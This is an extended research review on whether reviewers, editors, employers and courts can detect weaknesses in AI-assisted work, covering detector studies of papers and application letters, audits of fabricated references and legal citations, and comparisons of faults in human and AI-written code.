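Detection of LLM use is another weak point. The estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample of arXiv papers, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of a third method. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they almost certainly miss authors who edit the model's text heavily. Those authors are counted as writing without an LLM, so people who pasted in the model's output are overrepresented in the LLM-assisted group.

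Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied a similar detector to ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who wrote their own reviews gave LLM-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and the others 5.12. They also scored the LLM-assisted papers lower on presentation (2.30 against 2.61), so they don't seem to have found these papers especially polished. Authors choose whether to use an LLM, and Sharma and colleagues point out that inexperienced authors may be more likely to do so and may also do weaker work for unrelated reasons.

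All of the preprints predate the reasoning models released from late 2024 onward, and the detector was trained to recognize machine prose using text from GPT-3.5. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that later models could amplify, alter or reverse the effects.

### Did the reviewers change, or the papers?

If papers with long words no longer get higher scores, either reviewers have stopped rewarding long words or the papers that use them have got worse. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing 124,615 human reviews from ICLR with an existing collection of 81,850 machine-generated reviews. The machine reviews cover ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, but one family of models generated them all in early 2025 with one prompt. Any change over the years in the link between long words and machine scores must therefore come from the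 papers.

In the human reviews, an abstract with one standard deviation more long non-technical words scored 0.142 standard deviations higher at the start of the period, but 0.015 lower at the end. For the machine's scores, the figure barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Such words became much more common in submissions over the same period, especially after 2023. Human reviewers continued to reward varied sentence length, which the machine never did. Zheng infers that reviewers discounted a cue once it became easy to produce.

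Another possible explanation is that reviewers never cared about long words and judged only the research, but long words became more common in weak papers. The human figure would then fall. The machine's figure would fall with it only if the machine could tell weak research from strong, and Sharma and colleagues found that fully LLM-generated reviews give similar ratings and fail to discriminate by quality. Zheng's method requires that changes in the papers not push the human and machine figures in opposite directions. He tested this with forty lists of random words and found no such divergence, but random words would not reveal a change specific to weak papers with elaborate prose.

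Zheng also found that the abstracts on the conference's website are often revised versions that reviewers never saw. In a sample of submissions, the share with a changed abstract rose from 12% in 2018 to 72% in 2021, and changes were more common among accepted papers. When Zheng used recovered earlier versions, the decline was steeper. The same problem could affect other archive studies, including that of Kusumegi and colleagues, who drew their ICLR data from the same website and may have measured some revised text.

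### One journal's own files

Preprint archives don't record what happened at each journal, but the management journal *Organization Science* gave an internal task force access to its records. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and estimated AI use in the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial detector. Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and between January 2021 and January 2026 the average abstract became harder to read by 1.28 standard deviations on the Flesch scale. Heavily AI-written submissions account for nearly all of both changes.

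The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. Readability is in standard deviations, and higher values mean the text is easier to read.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Readability, all | Readability, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
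| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 | −0.52 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 | −1.09 |

The last two columns nearly provide the like-for-like comparison that the archive data lack. In every band, the papers that survived were a little more readable than the average submission. For heavily AI-written papers, this agrees with Kusumegi and colleagues, who also found that plainer text did better. For human-written papers the two studies disagree, because complex abstracts did slightly better in the preprint archives and slightly worse at this journal. The studies use the same formula, but Gartenberg and colleagues treat easy reading as good writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat difficulty as a traditional sign of merit.

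Readability was only weakly related to editors' decisions. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a desk-rejection rate about 2 to 3 percentage points lower, while a fully AI-written abstract was associated with a rate 19 to 30 points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors noticed deeper weaknesses and probably did not recognise the prose as a machine's. But they did not measure what editors recognised, and prejudice against AI-sounding text would produce similar figures. When they compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer reliably predicted the decision, but readability still did. This suggests that much of the gap reflects differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't, although few authors submit to one journal often enough for a precise comparison.

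The heavily AI-written abstracts had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail, which usually count as good writing, but they also had longer words and more jargon. Newport's *Easy is Overrated* quotes an essay in which the task force describes manuscripts that "look the same as ever" but whose writing "feels weightless". This is consistent with writing style failing as a cue at a glance but still working on closer reading. Closer reading takes more people, and the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60.

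The rejected papers give a reason to doubt publication as a proxy for quality. Gartenberg and colleagues traced 1.9% of rejected papers with AI scores above 70% to another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. None of the heavily AI-written papers reached a selective journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and most rejected manuscripts had not had time to complete another review. But a measure that counts publication anywhere, as in the preprint study, would record those eight as successes.

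### Application letters

Galdin and Silbert provide the best evidence on a written signal whose value can be measured without relying on the first reader's verdict. They found that tailored proposals stopped predicting whether freelance coders completed the job. Before LLMs, each extra point on an 18-point scale of tailoring went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker would finish the job and get five stars from the employer for the work. Afterwards the figure was −0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.26, so the fall is too large to be noise. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted success almost as well as before.

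Proposals' scores on the scale varied more after LLMs than before (a standard deviation of 4.63 against 2.96), so the proposals had not all come to look alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped them decide whom to hire. Likewise, a reviewer who still sees both neat and untidy papers can't assume that neatness indicates what it used to.

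Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. Cui and colleagues found that after the platform introduced its AI writing tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some letters in the second group may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers seem to have discounted good letters in general, including those that took real effort. Reviewers could likewise discount careful writing, even in sound papers.

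Both studies examine only short letters to strangers, and Galdin and Silbert could observe success only among the workers whom employers hired.

### Falling back on reputation

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the prose will turn to the author's pedigree and institution. LLMs make it easier for researchers to write in a second language, and this shift would take away some of that benefit. Their paper has no data on whether editors are doing this.

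Freelance employers did come to rely more on reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher used to help a worker as much as bidding $28 less, and later as much as bidding $46 less, while the value of a tailored proposal fell from $26 to $15. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, but they found no reliable change in its link to final offers. Employers seem to have used reputation to decide whom to talk to, much as an editor might use it to decide which papers to read carefully.

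Reputation was a poor replacement for written proposals as a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker outside the proposal and the bid, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. In their simulation of a market where written proposals carry no information, employers hire workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. In data from the five months after the tool's launch, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion.

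Nobody appears to have measured a similar shift among journal editors or referees. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than others. But Gartenberg and colleagues report one figure for the whole period, so we can't tell from it whether editors have come to rely more on where authors work. Topic or methods may also explain part of the gap. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, which makes it harder for them to fall back on prestige.

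Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might help by checking methods and claims directly. Whether prestige affects their judgments seems to depend on the system. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of one LLM reviewer, identical manuscripts received lower quality scores in every field when they had low-prestige affiliations. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that the authors' prestige affected neither the scores nor the error detection of two other models. One model's average scores were 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious names and 7.38 with obscure ones.

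## Invented references that passed expert review

Publication and review scores are weak evidence of whether a paper is right. A reference is easier to judge, because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Since ChatGPT appeared, references to works that don't exist have turned up in thousands of published papers and in many court filings. Reviewers clearly miss them, but it is harder to establish why. The reason matters because a reviewer who was misled by a plausible reference needs a different remedy from one who never looked at it.

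### Damaged references and invented ones

People often misspell names, give the wrong year or leave out co-authors when they write references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined computing-education papers and found that the most common mistake with authors was leaving some out. One paper cites a real brain-imaging study of people writing prose and code but omits two of its six authors. A reader can still find the study from its title.

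A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that a language model asked for citations can combine names, titles and venues that often occur together, in the correct format, without looking anything up. The resulting reference may have none of the small mistakes people make when citing. Ansari (2026) points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that a reader who sees "Smtih" can still identify Smith's paper. A fabricated reference may spell Smith's name correctly but cite a paper Smith never wrote.

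Some of the invalid references that people now blame on AI would probably have appeared anyway. Researchers copied citations from one another's reference lists, errors included, long before language models existed. Among the AI and security papers that Xu and colleagues checked, an average of 0.89% had at least one invalid citation in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

### One hundred references at NeurIPS

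Ansari classified 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

| Type, with Ansari's term | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented (total fabrication) | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", in a real engineering journal |
| Real and invented details mixed (partial attribute corruption) | 27 | Nine power-systems researchers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
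| Working identifier for another work (identifier hijacking) | 4 | A paper on few-shot learning whose arXiv number leads to a paper with a different title and authors |
| Unfilled template (placeholder hallucination) | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a link "to be updated" |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist (semantic hallucination) | 1 | A 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2 by "Nanda, N.", probably Neel Nanda, who wrote similar pieces that year |

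The data come from the detection company GPTZero. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed the references it flagged. Ansari then coded them alone, so we don't know whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The categories also overlap. A total fabrication is supposed to share nothing with any real work, not even an identifier, but Ansari puts at least one reference with a working arXiv number in that group.

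Ansari gave every reference a primary and a secondary code for the kind of deception it used, so every reference was bound to count as "compound", meaning that it combined several kinds. He presents this as his main finding and as the reason reviewers missed the references. The most common secondary code, in 63 cases, was a title that sounds right for the field, which is true of almost any title a language model invents. A more useful figure is that 33 references, counting both codes, had a working identifier that led to a different work.

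The sample also includes only fabricated references that reviewers missed. Reviewers may have spotted others, which the authors then removed before publication, so we can't use the 100 that remained to estimate what share reviewers catch.

### Other audits and their false alarms

Other researchers have searched published papers for invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, covered ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three large conferences on language technology. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked survey papers about language models. In most of these audits, software compared references with databases, and people then examined the ones that didn't match.

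| Audit | Papers covered | Suspects | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari (GPTZero's data) | 4,841, NeurIPS 2025 | – | 100 references in 53 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language technology, 2024–25 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, AI and security, 2020–25 | 2,530 references | 739 references in 604 papers |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225, computing education, 2021–26 | 464 references | 30 references in 14 papers |
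| İlter | 50, surveys of language models, 2025–26 | 326 references | 13 references in 4 papers |

More invented references are passing review. Sakai and colleagues found 20 papers containing them in 2024 and 275 in 2025. More than half of the 275 were at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. At the main computing-education conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

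The rates in the table aren't comparable, because the audits looked for different things. Xu and colleagues compared only titles. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title with false details such as invented authors, so a title check would have passed them. The share of wholly invented references was 66 of 100 at NeurIPS, 13 of 30 in computing education and 4 of 13 in the surveys. A tool that flags whatever it can't find will turn up more of these.

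Wherever we know how many references were flagged as suspect, most turned out not to be fabricated. The most striking case is İlter's audit, which reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys could not be traced. In November, after a reader's question, he corrected the figure to 0.14%. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was a fabricated reference.

The trouble began when İlter extracted references from PDF files. The extraction lost spaces, so documents' permanent identifiers ran into the next word and no longer worked. The software also treated fragments of tables and captions as references. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and three of those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter later found. The second time, he read the bibliographies from the papers' source files and stopped counting a failed lookup as evidence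 that a work doesn't exist. He prepared his verdicts with an AI assistant's help, and no second coder checked them.

Databases also cause false alarms. Many lack theses and workshop papers, and some records contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 author discrepancies by hand. In the largest group, 229, the reference in the printed paper was correct and the publisher's record was wrong. One record had split the name "Chesñevar" in two at the "ñ".

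Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of fabricated references without judging each one. They measured how many references matched no database before language models were widely used, and counted only the later excess as fabricated. From 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, they estimated that four large collections would gain 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The estimate depends on ordinary matching failures having stayed constant. A separate audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

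### Did the reviewers look?

The author names "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname" are suspicious even without a database search, as is "The AI Guy", whom one of the surveys lists as an author. A published computing-education paper cites "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly" for an article that doesn't exist. The real Andrew Luxton-Reilly is one of Denny's co-authors. Each name was a good cue that something was wrong. A reviewer who had read these entries would surely have stopped, so most likely nobody read them.

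In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors said they copied citation entries without checking them.

Reviewers may still form an impression of a reference list as a whole, since having many recent references helped predict acceptance in the PeerRead study. A fabricated reference makes the list longer and often more up to date, so it could improve that impression even if no one reads the entry.

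Most fabricated references are less crude than these. Ansari classified only six of the 100 as placeholders, counting both primary and secondary codes. Many of the others would pass a quick check, especially one that relies on familiar names. When Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed author to a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real citations. Failing to find the author is still a mild warning, since authors in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match any known researcher.

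A working link to the wrong paper reassures a reviewer who only checks that it opens, but not one who reads the title on the page. İlter found two references that were harder to catch because the arXiv number belonged to the real paper they misdescribed. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with a slightly longer title and an invented list of authors. A reviewer would have to compare the names to notice.

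Spot checks wouldn't help much either. The median paper in the audit by Sakai and colleagues has 39 references, and 49 of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two fabricated ones. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated and four reviewers each look up five at random, the chance that at least one of them checks the fabricated reference is 41%.

Reviewers certainly failed to check the crude fakes, which are a minority of the invented references. They probably failed to check many of the others too, since reviewers who pass over a placeholder like "Firstname Lastname" are unlikely to follow links elsewhere in the list. But nobody recorded what these reviewers looked at, and some may have checked a link or recognised a name and moved on.

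Later stages of review don't seem to remove many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to the published versions, they found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

### Which cues still work

Fabricated references share surface features. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models. A classifier using only the text of references gave a fabricated one a higher suspicion score than a real one 87.6% of the time. The main sign of fabrication was a short author list, averaging 1.81 names.

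That would be an excellent cue if fabricated references were common. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, 87.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.63, so a classifier set to catch 80% of fabricated references would also flag about 21% of real ones. Among the 9,012 references that İlter could check, it would catch ten of the 13 fabricated ones and wrongly flag about 1,900 real ones.

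Knowing who wrote a paper can also still help reviewers. On arXiv, papers with fabricated references had last authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, according to Zhao and colleagues. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. The old suspicion of unknown authors therefore has some basis for this kind of fault, though most newcomers' references are real.

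A fabricated reference might be a cue to deeper faults. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other problems. Sakai and colleagues, however, believe that the affected conference papers earned acceptance through their substance. None of these audits tested whether the papers' results were wrong more often, or whether the real sources they cite support their claims. Citing real sources that don't support the claims is also a problem in AI-written proofs.

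### Invented cases in court

An opposing lawyer gains from finding faults in a court filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

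He also attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, included its full text and added links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days.

The *Mata* details come from Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mainly records decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In the United States, people representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases and lawyers for the rest.

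The quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Late additions could still raise the recent figures.

Opposing lawyers caught many of the fakes. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, they reported 13 invented citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. But they don't always notice. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes two examples. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation, and in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court found the errors itself. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers that opposing counsel, the court or both had flagged.

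Judges have been fooled too. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in which a lower-court judge had sided with a party who apparently relied on invented cases. UNC Law Library adds that we see only the cases where someone was caught and the court reported it, so neither the database nor the NeurIPS sample can provide a miss rate.

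Courts now reward lawyers for finding fake citations and sometimes penalise them for failing to check, but referees have no comparable incentive to find invented references. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a court in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. In at least two other cases, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out fakes.

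Suspicion of AI can also be mistaken. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a brief attributed quotations to the wrong cases, which looked like another AI failure. Above the Law's *its not an ai hallucination its lazy editing of a human paralegal* (2026) reports that, after months of investigation and a hearing, the judge concluded that a paralegal had drafted the brief and that nobody had used generative AI.

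### Automated checks

Looking up 40 references by hand is tedious, but a program can do it easily. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models could spot errors introduced into real legal citations. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the cited case was swapped for another, but 37–61% in court opinions when only the page number was changed.

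Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted five kinds of error in excerpts from legal briefs and gave models search tools to find them. The best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of citations, only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the test citations contained a planted error. The proportion is presumably far lower in ordinary filings, which would also lower the share of correct flags. Newer models may do better.

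A paper with several flags is more likely to contain a fabricated reference than a paper with one, because parsing mistakes rarely occur several times in the same paper. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in 5% of papers with a single flag and 77% of those with four or more. But two-thirds of the papers with confirmed fabrications had only one or two flags, so a conference that acted only on four or more would miss most of them.

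Hybrid references are the hardest to detect. İlter's automatic comparison of titles and authors picked out only two of the nine fabricated references that he could trace to a real work. He recommends that reference-checking tools show their evidence and uncertainty instead of returning a pass or fail.

### Penalties

Penalties are becoming stricter. Denny and colleagues report that the computing society ACM may retract papers over integrity problems that AI caused, that some computing-education venues reject papers without review if they contain fabricated references, and that one journal forbids resubmission. arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for people who submit fabricated references.

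Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic punishment, because authors can pick up a fabricated reference in good faith. They found a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that doesn't exist, and more than one published paper cites it. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint that contained the same invented citation. An author who copies such an entry has been careless, but may never have used a language model. The figures from Sakai and colleagues also suggest that about 19 out of 20 accusations would be wrong if a venue punished authors based on a single automatic flag.

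Nobody appears to have compared venues that impose these penalties with venues that don't, and the newest rules are too recent to judge. Courts have been fining lawyers for longer, since 2023, and have raised the amounts because, in one judge's words, "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Even so, Liu and colleagues found that filings with invented citations kept increasing. They also tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The decline in court cases came after that experiment, and Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools.

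## Comparisons of faults in human-written and AI-written code

Code is easier to check in bulk than papers or proofs because other programs can scan, run and attack it. Researchers have used such programs to compare hundreds of thousands of human-written functions with AI-written ones. Years before language models wrote much code, researchers also tested a surface cue on human-written code and found that lines that look unusual are more likely to contain bugs.

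### Unusual lines in human code

Programmers repeat themselves a great deal, so a statistical model trained on a project's code can often guess the next word or symbol (a "token"). Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether bugs tend to sit where such a model guesses badly. Their measure is the entropy of a line:

H = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | h)

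N is the number of tokens in the line, and P(tᵢ | h) is the probability the model gives to token i in its context h. If each of four tokens has a probability of 1/2, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them instead has a probability of 1/1024 and the other three stay at 1/2, the entropy rises to 3.25 bits.

Ray and colleagues examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines had about 1.7 bits more entropy than other lines, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. When they included fixes of up to 30 lines, the gap shrank to 0.8 bits. Fixing the bug usually lowered the entropy. In the networking library Netty, one line called `setSuccess` where the surrounding code used `trySuccess`, and the correction cut the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

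Raw entropy was still a weak guide to where the bugs were. For a reviewer with time to inspect 5% of the lines, it did only 17% better than picking lines at random. Adjusting for the type of statement made it more than twice as good as random, and about as useful as two standard bug-finding programs. Entropy can mislead reviewers because some correct lines look odd only because they are new, while some bugs look like normal code. In one case, a programmer copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line matched code elsewhere in the project, so fixing it raised the line's entropy by 5.75 bits.

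### Unusual lines in AI-written code

*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) calls the link between bugs and unusual code well established, though the evidence comes mostly from simple statistical models. There is good reason to doubt that the link holds for AI-written code, because a language model writes by choosing likely tokens, so its mistakes may look ordinary.

In the largest test, reported in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) paired each of 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three AI models wrote from the same short description. They counted the warnings from static analysers, which search code for known bad patterns without executing it. To measure predictability, they replaced names with placeholders so that only the structure of the code counted, and they adjusted for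 length.

In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. Code from OpenAI's models showed the same weak pattern. In Python, the correlation was negative for the other two models (−0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.14 for Qwen2.5-Coder), so their more predictable code tended to have more warnings. Much of that predictable code was boilerplate, such as empty class scaffolding and arguments that the function never used. In C, the correlations were near zero or weakly positive for both human and AI code.

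Unused arguments are untidy but often harmless, so they are weaker evidence of a reversal than real bug fixes would be. Nobody appears to have repeated Ray and colleagues' test on bug fixes in AI-written code. In the closest result, cited by Improta and colleagues, Jesse and colleagues found that code-completion models reproduce simple one-statement bugs, and that these can look as natural as their corrections.

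A model's uncertainty while writing code is a related signal. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites an experiment in which generated code was less often correct when the model's entropy was higher. How well this signal works depends on the model. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) plots uncertainty for several models on what appear to be the same 164 programming problems. One model got 139 right, and its correct programs clustered at low uncertainty. Another got 85 right and 79 wrong, and many of its wrong programs also had low uncertainty.

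Averaging over a whole program also hides the signal. In the example above, one surprising token raised the average for a four-token line by 2.25 bits, but it would raise the average for a 400-token program by only about 0.02 bits. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore gives extra weight to the few most uncertain tokens. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained a small model to predict which lines of an AI-written program would need editing. It scored about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average edit rate for every line and 1 means perfect. A tool could use these signals to highlight lines for a reviewer, who can't see them by reading the code.

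### Matched functions from people and models

The same comparison of matched functions gives the most detailed count of which faults are more common in human-written code and which are more common in AI-written code. The OpenAI models were gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. All the models in the main comparison are much less capable than those of late 2026. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning. "Quality" covers problems such as unused variables and overly complicated logic, and "security" covers patterns an attacker might exploit.

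| Language and type of warning | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, quality | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, quality | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, quality | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The differences between models are often larger than the difference between models and people. In Java, Qwen2.5-Coder's code had fewer quality warnings than the human programmers' code, and DeepSeek-Coder's had twice as many. The security results are more consistent, at least in Python and Java, where every model did worse than people.

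The kinds of fault also differ. In Python, the scanner found 13,419 places where ChatGPT's code might let an attacker run operating-system commands, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code wrote sensitive information to log files about eight times as often as human code did. In C, the scanner found 29,164 classic buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in the human code, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the models. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code had more high-severity vulnerabilities, but when C was added, human code had more in that language.

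The reversal, however, depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. Human C functions had 13,565 severe security findings and the models' functions had between 5,941 and 11,491, but the human functions averaged 26 lines, compared with 7 to 15 for the models. Per thousand lines, there were roughly 1.8 severe findings for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. Counting per function is fairer if the shorter functions do everything the human ones do. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models often left out error handling and unusual cases, but they did not test whether any of the functions worked.

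They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the harder tasks. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and it had about as many quality warnings overall as the human code (933 compared with 947). Security findings still appeared in more of its functions (30.2%) than of the human ones (22.7%). The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and could have been due to chance in Java. Older models had shared a weakness on these tasks, so the selection may have put any model with similar tendencies at a disadvantage.

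Static analysers mostly miss code that runs but gives the wrong answer. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, in a version updated to June 2026) covers such bugs in its review of 126 studies. The studies most often reported functional and stability bugs (roughly, wrong results and crashes) and attributed many of them to hallucination. How often researchers report a type of bug may differ from how often it occurs. In one survey that Gao and colleagues describe, 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to fix. Misunderstood requirements and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes people make, were harder to diagnose.

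These counts show that a reviewer who looks for the usual human faults when checking AI-written code may be looking for the wrong ones. They don't show that reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code, which only experiments and project records can test.

### How far to trust the scanners

Static analysers overlook most vulnerabilities. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports that two leading tools, SonarQube and CodeQL, found on average 19% and 28% of the known vulnerabilities in its test projects. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared analysers' warnings with the results of actual attacks on applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Semgrep, the scanner that Improta and colleagues used for security, flagged only 32.4% of the applications that the attacks broke into. Across the paper's tests, a flagged program was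 barely more likely than chance to be insecure.

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert checked individual warnings on AI-written projects and judged 74% of Semgrep's and 82% of CodeQL's to be correct. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can hold because the expert judged whether the flagged lines contained a real weakness, while the attacks tested whether someone could exploit the program. Also, if three-quarters of all programs are insecure, a scanner that flags programs at random will be right three-quarters of the time.

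Improta and colleagues argue that a scanner's false alarms affect every author equally and so cancel out. That is reasonable for many rules, but it doesn't cover faults the scanner misses. If its rules describe human mistakes better than machine ones, the comparison will make AI code look safer than it is. Scanners also can't flag code they can't parse, and 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions were empty or malformed, which partly explains its low count of security faults.

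Some vendors claim their tools find far more flaws. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used their company's analyser on 3,500 pieces of code from seven models and judged 55.8% vulnerable. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. On a smaller set, six other tools missed 88 of 90 flaws that the company's analyser had proved with a mathematical solver.

Many of the 90 flaws were similar to the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n four-byte whole numbers. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is too big for 32-bit arithmetic and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves room for only one number. The proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where it would not wrap around for an n of that size. Blain and Noiseux did trigger six of seven selected flaws by running the code, but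 the gap between their tool and the others partly reflects what they count as a flaw.

### Security weaknesses in recent models

Attacking a program is a more reliable test of its security than scanning it. The often-quoted figure that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable dates from 2021, but more recent tests still find high rates. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that attacks succeed against around half of the functionally correct programs in one benchmark, and that in another, most of the working solutions written by coding agents are insecure.

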